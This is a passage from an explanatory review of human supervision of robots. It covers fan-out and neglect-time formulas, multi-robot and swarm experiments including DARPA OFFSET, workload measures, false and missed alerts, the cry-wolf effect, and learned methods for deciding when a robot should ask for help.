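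The effects of a robot's record and a supervisor's experience also seem to conflict. People stepped in sooner with a robot arm that usually succeeded, but people who knew the tunnel robot well stepped in later. This may be because the tunnel robot could often recover, so people learned from experience that waiting was worthwhile. A shape that the arm put in the wrong hole stayed there, so people had no reason to wait once the arm seemed to be going wrong, even if they knew it was usually right. To test this, researchers could let the same robot retry failed placements in some sessions but not in others. If this explanation is right, people should wait longer when the robot can retry, even if it fails just as often on the first attempt.

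None of the six studies had the same people supervise a robot that could both crash and get stuck. It is therefore unknown whether someone who steps in early to prevent a collision also loses patience quickly with a robot that is merely slow.

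## Experiments and field exercises with one supervisor and many robots

A supervisor with only one robot loses little by waiting to see whether it frees itself, but a supervisor with ten leaves the other nine unwatched while waiting on one or intervening to help it. Researchers first treated this as a practical question of how many robots one person can handle. The answer depends heavily on how readily that person steps in.

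### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Most robots do worse the longer a person leaves them alone. They reach a goal and stop, drift off course, or meet something they can't get round. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define *neglect time* as how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the supervisor then needs to put it right, including the time spent working out what has happened. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because much of it is thinking, which nobody can time directly.) *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can handle:

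fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If a robot has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the fan-out is (60 + 15)/15 = 5, because the supervisor can spend 15 seconds on each of four other robots before the first one needs help again. If the supervisor also steps in when the robot would have coped alone, and so leaves it alone for only 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls to (30 + 15)/15 = 3, although the robot is as capable as before.

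In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users often intervened before the robot had detected anything wrong. Some of these interventions were sensible, since a robot heading into a dead end may be closing on its target quickly and still need to turn back. They therefore describe two ways to measure neglect time. An engineer can give the robot random goals and time how long it keeps making progress, which depends only on the robot and the terrain. The engineer can also watch real use and time the gap between instructions, which also reflects the user's habits. This second figure will be shorter when users distrust the robot, because they will intervene much sooner.

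In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) added the demands of "false alarms due to erroneous interactions" to the fan-out formula, which seems close to counting unneeded interventions. In experiments with real and virtual humanoid football robots, the predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every case. Adding a demand to the formula can only lower the result, so the useful finding is that the drop was large enough to matter.

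### Queues and unnoticed problems

The formula describes an ideal supervisor whose robots take turns to need help. Real robots sometimes need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a robot spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

If the robot in the example waits 15 seconds each time, its fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3, as it does with the unneeded interventions.

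Part of this waiting is unavoidable, even for a supervisor who notices every problem immediately. The table applies standard queueing theory to the example, assuming that neglect and interaction times vary randomly (with exponential distributions) and that the supervisor helps robots in the order they need it.

| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention | Average number of robots working |
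|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 seconds | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 49 seconds | 3.9 |

Going from five robots to eight adds less than one working robot. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, which would make four robots the limit here. If unnecessary interventions halve the time between visits, a supervisor with five robots is busy 96% of the time and the average wait rises from 19 seconds to 33. A robot in real trouble may then have to wait while the supervisor attends to robots that didn't need help.

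The table is still optimistic, because a supervisor can also fail to notice that a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell call this a wait due to loss of situation awareness, and say it can last from seconds to minutes. In their simulated mission, one operator supervised four armed drones. Including all the waits cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could handle by up to 67%, and failures to notice were the largest cause. Even with highly automated vehicles that needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. These predictions are upper limits, and Cummings and Mitchell don't offer them as estimates of how many drones a person can actually manage.

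### How people behaved with two to eight robots

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared the formulas with what people did. Twelve participants supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from an unfamiliar maze. The participant chose each robot's destination and could redraw its route. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map before the robot could pick it up. This task stood in for examining a camera image. Participants gained a point for each object fetched and lost a point for each robot still in the maze at the end.

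People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but not with eight. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

The time people spent on each interaction hardly changed with the size of the team, but neglect time rose sharply. Crandall and Cummings explain that people with few robots tended to micro-manage them, changing goals and routes when a robot seemed to behave erratically. With more robots, they paid less attention to local movements and more to overall strategy. (Larger teams also went deeper into the maze, so their journeys took longer anyway.)

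This is a serious problem for the fan-out formula, because measurements from the two-robot teams gave a much lower fan-out than measurements from the eight-robot teams, even though the robots were identical. Olsen and Wood's older method in *Fan-out*, which averages the number of active robots, had the same fault. Adding wait times made the predictions more consistent, but they were too low.

The drop from five robots to three in the example above assumes that the supervisor steps in every 30 seconds however many robots there are. If some of those interventions happen only because the supervisor has time to spare, they should become rarer as the team grows. Crandall and Cummings did not record which route changes the robots needed, so their experiment cannot show how many of the abandoned interventions were unneeded.

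### Advice on which robot needs attention

People also got worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew, judged against Crandall and Cummings's estimate of the best choice. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tried to correct this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011). In their earlier study of 16 people, participants with eight robots often sent too many into the maze, then spent the last minute trying to get them out. Only three participants deliberately left some robots unused.

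The researchers built a simulation from that study's data and used it to search for the best order of priorities in each minute of the mission. The simulation predicted that people who followed these priorities would score nearly three points more. Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In guided mode, the screen highlighted the recommended robots, but they could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and the computer picked the robot.

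The scores did not differs significantly (p = 0.609). In automatic mode, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction than in manual mode, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they had not chosen. Over dozens of interactions, this extra switching time used up much of the benefit of better priorities. A small hardware change was also enough to invalidate the simulation's original predictions. A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for a map search from 20 seconds to 15.

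Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide a supervisor's attention but not dictate it. The scores alone don't support this, since guided mode did no better than automatic mode. (The reported test treats the 36 sessions as if they came from 36 people, although 12 people each tried all three modes. This makes a real difference harder to detect.) The better argument is that any such model will sometimes be wrong, so a supervisor needs to be able to ignore it. Eight of the 12 participants preferred guided mode and eight liked automatic mode least, but only automatic mode lowered the workload they reported.

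A larger experiment supports the same conclusion, but with a complication. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had 24 pairs of people supervise simulated robots searching for disaster victims, with 24 robots per pair. In half of the pairs, each person supervised 12 robots, and in the other half, the two people shared all 24. The robots explored by themselves, and a participant who saw a victim on a robot's camera could take over the robot and mark the victim's position on a map.

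In some sessions, the computer beeped after a person had spent 30 seconds on one robot. It then either suggested moving on or switched the person to another robot five seconds later. Without prompts, people with their own 12 robots marked victims an average of 103 seconds after they appeared. The average was 88 seconds with suggestions and 129 seconds with forced switches. Forced switching may have done badly partly because the computer picked the next robot at random. Neither kind of prompt changed how many victims people found.

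Sharing the robots didn't significantly change the number of victims found or missed either, but it changed how people worked. Those with their own robots drove them by hand for 78% of each 25-minute session, compared with 70% for those who shared. Pairs who shared also talked for about three times as long. The busier member of a pair reported less workload when the pair shared the robots than when they divided them, while the less busy members reported similar workloads. Gao and colleagues infer that partners took over some of each other's work, which can't happen when someone supervises alone.

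### Measuring workload

Gao and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, usually after a task. The questionnaire is cheap and covers kinds of strain that no sensor measures directly. But a rating given after 25 minutes doesn't identify which minute was hardest, and people may use the scale differently. Sharing the robots lowered the ratings significantly (p = 0.042), but the reported effect size implies that the test treated 144 ratings from 24 pairs as independent, which makes the evidence weaker than it appears.

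Another approach is to give the supervisor a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and see how much of it they complete. Goodrich and colleagues did this in the maze experiment described earlier. Olsen and Goodrich recommend the method for comparing designs, since a person who solves more problems while the robot does equally well must have more attention to spare. The method doesn't measure the absolute amount of free time. The second task also takes attention away from the robots, so it can cause the lapses the researcher wants to study. It would be hard to justify when a lapse could hurt someone.

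Physiological methods estimate workload from signals such as heart rate, breathing and speech. They can produce an estimate every few seconds without interrupting anyone, so they are useful outside the laboratory. Their main weakness is that anxiety and fatigue also raise heart rate. The most ambitious field test of one person with many robots used this approach.

### The OFFSET field exercises

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme to develop swarms of ground and air robots for use in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports measurements from one team's work at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarm had to search a mock town, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags stood in for people, bombs and clues,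 and some of the tags could disable a vehicle electronically.

The study's two commanders had both helped develop the system. They mostly took turns, working in virtual reality from a room with no view of the vehicles. Adams and colleagues collected physiological data in 12 shifts. Eight were at the training site, but because of rain the other four took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

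The figure of 100 vehicles includes simulated ones. On 16 November, one commander had 91 physical vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The number sent out during the shift passed 100 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. The shift with the most physical vehicles, 140, had both commanders working at once. Even when one person gave the swarm its orders, other people changed batteries, watched for hazards on the ground and relayed messages.

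### How often the commanders were overloaded

Every five seconds, the researchers' software estimated each commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100. It counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. These thresholds and the neural networks that produced the estimates came from laboratory work in which a person supervised one simulated aircraft. Nobody had tested whether swarm commanders start to make mistakes at a workload of 60.

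Of 12,181 workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) were above the overload threshold, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues also write that workload crossed the threshold "frequently", which is consistent with the small total because the crossings were usually brief. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams as saying that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

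The average also hides large differences between shifts, and the number of vehicles does not explain them.

| Shift | Vehicles | Estimates above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 physical, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 125 simulated, later 81 physical and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 physical and 50 simulated, with two commanders (one measured) | 0% |

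The peaks mostly came when the commander had to do things by hand. On 16 November, while important visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were above the threshold. The commander was clearing vehicle traffic jams earlier than usual, issuing new orders and working out which vehicles the tags had disabled. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the commander struggled to get simulated vehicles to accept orders. One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. On one such occasion, sending out a physical drone instead of a simulated one could have endangered people on the ground.

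The 3.1% figure may be too high or too low. The software probably overestimated physical workload when the commanders were stressed. Just before the visitors' demonstration, it put one commander's physical workload at 61, while the commander rated it at 18 and reported high stress. But the headset could not track eye movements, so the software used a fixed average for visual workload and would have missed any peaks. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values in a plausible range.

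The commanders' own accounts don't match the estimates well either. The commander who accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates did not recall ever being too overloaded to perform well. The other 114 were for the commander who felt "red lined".

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, which is good evidence that trained developers can direct a swarm of this size for hours. It doesn't establish that a newly trained operator could, or that the commanders noticed everything they should have.

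### Directing a swarm and guarding each robot

If one person supervised 100 robots one at a time and spent 15 seconds on each, every robot would have to work unattended for 99 × 15 seconds, or about 25 minutes. That is longer than the battery life of the drones at Fort Campbell, which was 10 to 20 minutes.

The commanders managed because they rarely dealt with individual vehicles. They launched a plan prepared before the mission, or chose a tactic such as surveying a building, and the software picked suitable vehicles. Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. If each group needed 15 seconds of attention after every minute, five groups of 20 vehicles would take no more of a commander's time than the five robots in the first example.

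The vehicles planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and flew home when disabled. If one got stuck, the commander normally waited for it to free itself, and could "nudge" it if it did not. These decisions depend on whether a vehicle is making progress, like those in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment, and are very different from judging whether a vehicle has detected the wall in front of it.

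On 17 November, the OFFSET commander launched a plan at 13:31 in strong wind, while the display wasn't receiving the vehicles' positions. Drones of one older model began to fall from the sky almost immediately. The commander started ordering the rest of that model home at 13:37, after the display had recovered. Someone directing a swarm can limit the damage from a fault like this, but can't watch each drone closely enough to prevent the first crash. OFFSET is therefore weak evidence about how many robots a person could protect from collisions.

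### How load may change the decision to step in

A busy supervisor might step in less often for several reasons, which have different consequences. One is a higher threshold for intervening, because time spent on one robot is taken from the others. In the obstacle game, if being busy makes an intervention 60% as bad as a crash instead of 50%, the likelihood ratio that justifies stepping in rises from four to six. The supervisor is then right to step in less often.

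Alternatively, the supervisor may keep the same threshold but reach each robot late and have only a moment to judge it, or never look at some robots. The table extends the earlier signal detection example of 100 encounters in which 20 robots have overlooked an obstacle. It represents a rushed judgment by lowering sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 1.5.

| Supervisor | Failures caught | Unneeded interventions |
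|---|---|---|
| Has enough time for every robot | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Raises the threshold | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Gets to each robot late and judges in a hurry | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Never looks at one robot in five | 9.9 | 2.9 |

All three kinds of busy supervisor catch fewer failures. Supervisors who raise their threshold for intervening catch about an eighth fewer, but they also make about a third fewer unneeded interventions. Those who hurry catch nearly a third fewer failures and make no fewer unneeded interventions. A researcher who counted only interventions could easily conclude that a supervisor had become more patient when the supervisor had actually stopped looking.

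The maze experiment fits more than one of these explanations. People with larger teams left robots alone for longer, perhaps because they no longer thought small detours worth correcting or because they did not see them. Cummings and Mitchell's results support late detection, since failures to notice caused most of the lost capacity. So does the driving research described earlier, in which evidence of danger seemed to build up more slowly while drivers looked away. Recording where supervisors look would help to show whether they watched a robot approach a wall and decided not to act, or were looking at another robot. An alert could help more in the second case, if false alarms were not too frequent.

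### Too little to do

Supervisors can still struggle to pay attention when they have fewer robots. Cummings and Mitchell note that low workload can also reduce situation awareness, through boredom and complacency. People also get worse at detecting rare events during a long watch, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour.

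Most of the experiments in this section were too short or too busy to show such a decline. The maze missions lasted eight minutes. The searches for victims lasted 25 minutes, and people drove robots by hand for most of that time. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, but no workload estimate fell to the underload threshold.

Too little work may also affect supervisors differently depending on what they can do. People with two robots in the maze used their spare time to redraw routes, so having too little to do may have led to unneeded interventions. A supervisor who can only stop a robot, and almost never needs to, can't fill the time that way and seems more likely to stop paying attention. After half an hour with automation that worked, some drivers on the test track watched their car approach an obstacle and did nothing.

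More reliable robots make this harder to avoid. If the neglect time in the first example rose from one minute to one hour, a supervisor with five robots would be busy about 2% of the time and get one call for help every 12 minutes. The formula would allow this person 241 robots, which would be tempting for anyone staffing a commercial fleet. But that figure depends on the robots needing help at different times. At Fort Campbell, a single network fault could cut off the whole swarm, and one windy afternoon brought down several drones within minutes.

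## Experiments on false and missed alerts

A supervisor with more robots than they can watch must rely on alerts for some of them. An alert may come from a separate warning system or from the robot itself, as a request for help. As real danger becomes rarer, false alerts increasingly outnumber true ones.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose software checks robots 100,000 times, and a robot is in danger in 100 of those checks. If the software detects 99% of the dangers and gives a false alert in 1% of the safe checks, it gives 99 true alerts and 999 false ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts are true, or about 9%, although it is right in 99% of its checks. The absence of an alert is far more reliable, since a robot is in danger in only about one of every 99,000 checks without an alert.

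Whether a supervisor should intervene after such an alert depends on how bad a crash is compared with an intervention. In the obstacle game, the penalty for an intervention is half the penalty for a crash, so intervening on a 9% chance of a crash would be a mistake. But if a crash is 100 times as bad as an intervention, intervening at every alert is much better than ignoring them all.

Supervisors can often check whether an alert is true before they decide whether to intervene. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives a rule for when to check, based on work by Yang. Let r be the loss from intervening and k the loss from checking, both as fractions of the loss from a crash, and assume that checking always reveals the truth. The supervisor should check if the chance that the alert is true lies between k/(1 − r) and 1 − k/r. Above that range they should intervene at once, and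 below it they should ignore the alert. If r is 0.5 and k is 0.02, the range runs from 4% to 96%, so the supervisor should check an alert that has a 9% chance of being true. If the supervisor is busy and k is 0.05, the range starts at 10%, so they should ignore the same alert. The designer would have to make false alerts rarer or checking quicker, since telling this supervisor to be more vigilant would not help.

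People adjust to the accuracy of alerts. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect aid. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of alerts that were true, the rate at which people acted on alerts without checking them rose by about seven percentage points. The rate at which they checked alerts fell by about five points, though only three studies measured this.

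### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alert system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines *compliance* as the tendency to act on an alert and *reliance* as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. False alerts make an alert less informative and misses make silence less informative, so the natural hypothesis is that false alerts reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. This would be sensible. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast, but has never failed to detect a fire, can still reasonably assume there is no fire while it is quiet.

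Dixon and Wickens tested the hypothesis in two experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Participants flew a simulated drone through a series of mission legs, searched for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for system failures. An aid was designed to sound when a system failed. When the aid missed more failures, only measures of reliance changed, as the hypothesis predicts. When it gave more false alerts, compliance fell and reliance seemed to fall too, although the experiments were too small to establish the effect on reliance.

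In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of this work with 39 student pilots and recorded where the pilots looked. Each pilot encountered ten system failures and had no aid, a perfect aid or one of two faulty aids. One faulty aid gave three false alerts and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alert and missed three failures.

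| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alerts | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delays broadly fit Meyer's distinction. Pilots whose aid erred mostly by missing failures looked at the gauges more often during quiet periods, but responded to alerts as promptly as those with a perfect aid. Pilots whose aid erred mostly by giving false alerts were slow to look, and then seem to have spent about seven more seconds checking before they responded. This is a large effect, given that nine of the aid's 12 alerts were true. The researchers had told the pilots which kind of error to expect, which may have mattered more than the three false alerts.

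When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and pilots with any aid responded faster than those without one. The faulty aids therefore helped pilots who were not busy but worsened the performance of those who were inspecting a target.

### Do false alerts also reduce reliance?

The hypothesis does not predict that pilots with the false-alert-prone aid would look at the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect aid, as the table shows they did. When the false-alert-prone aid was silent, pilots could rely on that silence nearly as much as they could with the perfect aid. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a more sensitive test, with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge that took some mental effort to read. In half of 80 trials,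 the gauge left its safe range. A false-alert-prone aid caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A miss-prone aid never gave a false alert but caught only eight failures. Of the other two groups, one had a perfect aid and one had no aid.

Students with the false-alert-prone aid could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. If false alerts affected only compliance, these students would have tracked the target as well before an alert as those with the perfect aid. But their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 for a perfect aid or none. (The researchers give 98 and 131 for these last two groups but seem to have swapped them.) Students with the false-alert-prone aid also took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts, compared with 0.41 for those with the perfect aid. Students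 with the miss-prone aid were not slowed in this way and responded to its few alerts in 0.37 seconds.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, and that false alerts do more harm than misses. But the aid prone to false alerts sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. A student who is 90% sure of hearing an alert within a few seconds has good reason to read the gauge in advance, however much they trust the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but note that these students were slower to decide, not faster. They also suggest that the frequent sounds may have distracted the students, or that obvious errors may have lowered their trust in the aid as a whole. Testing an aid that rarely sounded, but had the same share of false alerts, would help show whether people were preparing for the next alert or had stopped trusting the aid's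 silence.

It is also doubtful that false alerts are generally worse than missed ones. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people were about 25% less likely to act on an alert without checking it when the share of true alerts fell from 90% to 70%. Reliance changed just as much when the share of silent periods in which nothing was wrong fell by only five points, from 98% to 93%, so these people reacted more strongly to misses for each point of reliability lost.

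### Individual differences in attention control

Differences between people may explain some of the disagreement. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, had 24 students act as a tank gunner while operating a ground robot and answering spoken questions. In different sessions, the students watched the robot's video, examined images it had taken or drove it by joystick. A vibrating belt and an on-screen icon signalled the direction of hostile targets.

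Half of the students had an aid that signalled all ten hostile targets in each session but also gave eight false alerts. The other half had an aid that gave no false alerts but signalled only two of the ten. Before the experiment, all the students rated their ability to focus and shift their attention in a 21-item questionnaire.

Participants who reported good attention control found more hostile targets with the miss-prone aid, and those who reported poor control found more with the false-alert-prone aid. The same pattern appeared in their performance on the robot task. Chen and Terrence explain that people with good attention control ignored many of the false-alert-prone aid's signals, even though it signalled every target, and searched for themselves when using the miss-prone aid. People with poor control followed the signals from both aids, which worked well only when the aid signalled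 every target.

This could matter when choosing alert settings for individual supervisors, but each combination of aid and attention control contained only about six people. A similar interaction for unsignalled civilian targets was not significant, although the researchers report that it was. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. The students rated their own attention control, and someone who says they can shift attention easily may just be more confident in their own judgment than in a machine's.

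### The cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond slowly or not at all to true alerts after too many false ones. The laboratory results above fit this, but *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no sign of it among working air traffic controllers. The researchers examined radar records for 497 alerts that two aircraft were about to come too close, 47% of which were false. At facilities with a higher rate of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond late to them, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often.

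One likely reason is that the controllers could see why an alert had sounded. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), the alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead, so it would sound for two aircraft on converging paths even if one was about to turn away as planned. Some false alerts also involve aircraft worth watching. Many controllers would watch two aircraft at the same altitude that pass just over five nautical miles apart, even though the aircraft keep their required separation. A robot supervisor may be equally tolerant of an alert about a robot that heads for a wall and turns at the last moment, but less tolerant of one about a robot in the middle of an empty room.

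Controllers also often acted before the alert sounded, so they did not depend on it the way a pilot busy with another display did. We can therefore infer little from the findings about a supervisor who looks at a robot only when it signals for help. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which examines 315 alerts in West African airspace, suggests that a cry-wolf effect could still occur if false alerts are frequent and sound the same as a system's other alarms. A direct test would give people the same number of false alerts with a visible cause as without one.

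### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Designers often cite a rule that automation is worse than no automation if it is correct less than about 70% of the time. The rule comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of 16 studies that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no significant difference. A line fitted to these scores crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor harmed performance, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

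Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and obtained the line

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

where the effect is in standard deviations and reliability runs from 0 to 1. It crosses zero at 65%, but the confidence interval stretches from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found that an aid made performance worse, both from Dixon and Wickens's research group and with very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point at all.

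The comparisons also suggest that the other demands on a person matter as much as the aid's reliability. In all 19 comparisons where people had only one task, average performance was better with the aid, even when it was right only about two-thirds of the time. All the harmful effects occurred when people were doing several things at once. For example, Dixon and Wickens's drone aids made some aspects of performance significantly worse than no aid when the aids were right 64% of the time, but not when they were right 80% of the time. An aid that people can ignore should do no harm unless it distracts them or leads them to look in the wrong place, which is more likely when they are busy.

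In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable with no aid. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to detect a signal. The 60% aid did not, though that doesn't mean it made detection worse.

A single reliability figure is a poor basis for any such rule, because it depends on how often danger occurs. In one of Schuler's experiments, a simulated detector always caught 80% of threats and gave a false alert in 40% of safe trials. When threats appeared in half of the trials, the detector was right 70% of the time, and 67% of its alerts were true. When they appeared in a tenth of the trials, it was still right 62% of the time, but only 18% of its alerts were true. The figure also depends on which uneventful moments the designer counts. Rein and colleagues found that an air traffic warning system was above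 the 65% mark if they counted all the aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no alert, and below it if they counted none of them. In the example at the start of this section, a system that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable.

### When a robot should ask for help

A robot's request for help is a kind of alert, but the person who receives it may not be able to help. Earlier methods mostly based the decision to ask on the robot's own condition, such as how uncertain it was about what to do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead trained a robot to ask when it was both unlikely to recover alone and likely to benefit from a person's help.

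Suppose a robot has stopped in a narrow passage. If it seldom frees itself there and operators usually can free it, it should ask for help. If operators usually send it somewhere worse, it may do better to keep trying. A rule that only detects whether the robot has stopped would trigger a request for help in both cases.

The training data came from simulated tunnel runs, with interventions modelled on those of the 27 people in the tunnel experiment described earlier. A neural network used the robot's recent movement, its exploration progress and a map of its immediate surroundings to estimate the long-term value of asking for help and of continuing alone. The robot asked when asking had the higher estimated value. During training, the network also predicted how much progress the robot would make without help and how much it would make after an intervention. Making these predictions helped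 the network learn which features of a situation mattered, though the predictions did not directly determine when the robot asked. The researchers later found that the robot asked most often when the network predicted little progress alone and, among those situations, when it predicted that help would be useful.

During training, the robot earned one point for each step on which it explored new ground alone, and between six and 11 points for a request followed by an intervention and any progress. The reward did not subtract the progress that the robot would have made anyway, so it could favour some unnecessary requests. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and found that the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

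A later experiment tested the method on a real robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot exploring outdoors. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions in random order while checking whether the robot had labelled objects correctly in its camera images. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert if the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for ten seconds. In the third, the learned method triggered the alerts.

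| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored significantly more with learned alerts than in either of the other sessions, and people reported significantly less workload. Participants said the alerts reminded them to return to the robot when they were busy with the images. This may be why 17 interruptions in ten minutes did not make the work feel harder than having to remember to check on the robot.

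Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session with the fixed rules and about seven with the learned method. Unsuccessful alerts fell much further, from about nine to four. The learned method therefore seems to have worked mainly by leaving out alerts that would have achieved little. However, the researchers counted an alert as successful only if the robot made progress before the next one, so the fixed-rule alerts, which were more frequent, had less time to succeed. The study also doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better moments from the benefit of interrupting less. Comparing the learned method with fixed rules adjusted to produce 10.7 alerts per session would do so.

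Neither trust (p = 0.33) nor ratings of the alerts' usefulness differed significantly between the sessions. Average trust was slightly higher with the fixed rules. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people could understand these alerts more easily because they sounded when the robot had visibly stopped. With 20 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust. The robot in the experiment wasted time when it got stuck, so the results do not show how people would respond to learned alerts about collisions.

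### Setting an alert threshold when the supervisor has one too

According to Wickens and colleagues, designers usually set alert thresholds low because they prefer false alerts to misses. A low threshold makes sense if the supervisor acts on every alert. But a supervisor who checks each alert applies a second threshold, so the team intervenes only when the evidence of danger meets both.

The table applies this to 100 encounters in the obstacle game, 20 of them with an overlooked obstacle. It assumes that the machine and the supervisor are equally good at recognising failures (d′ = 2) and make independent errors, and that the supervisor looks only when an alert sounds. The penalty is again 1 for a crash and 0.5 for an intervention.

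| Arrangement | Alerts | Failures caught | Unneeded interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watches everything without alerts | – | 12.4 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| Machine and supervisor each use the threshold that would be best alone | 16 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Both lower their thresholds to suit the pair | 32 | 14.9 | 2.6 | 13.9 |
| Machine lowers its threshold further, and supervisor demands more evidence in response | 60 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 14.5 |

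If the supervisor and the machine each use the threshold that would be best when working alone, the pair does worse than either would alone. They make almost no unneeded interventions but let more than 12 of the 20 failures end in a crash. Each needs to act on weaker evidence than it would alone, because the other provides a second check. But if the machine's threshold is too low, its alerts are weak evidence of a failure, and a sensible supervisor becomes harder to convince. Alerts nearly double, yet the pair catches slightly fewer failures.

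A robot and its supervisor do worse together if they tend to make the same mistakes. AIM, a method by Wan and colleagues, learns to approximate when a person would intervene and uses this to decide when the robot should ask for help. As with HG-DAgger, an overcautious person would probably produce an overcautious robot, and would then be inclined to confirm its false alerts. The robot may also give no alert for dangers that the person tends to overlook.

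Checking an alert also takes time. The earlier robot travels at 3 units per second and must start turning 3 units from a wall. If the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to check an alert and begin steering the robot away, the alert must sound when the robot is at least 7.5 units from the wall. At that distance, a robot that turns only at its limit moves the same way whether or not it has detected the wall, so an alert based on movement alone would have to sound for every robot approaching a wall or come too late.

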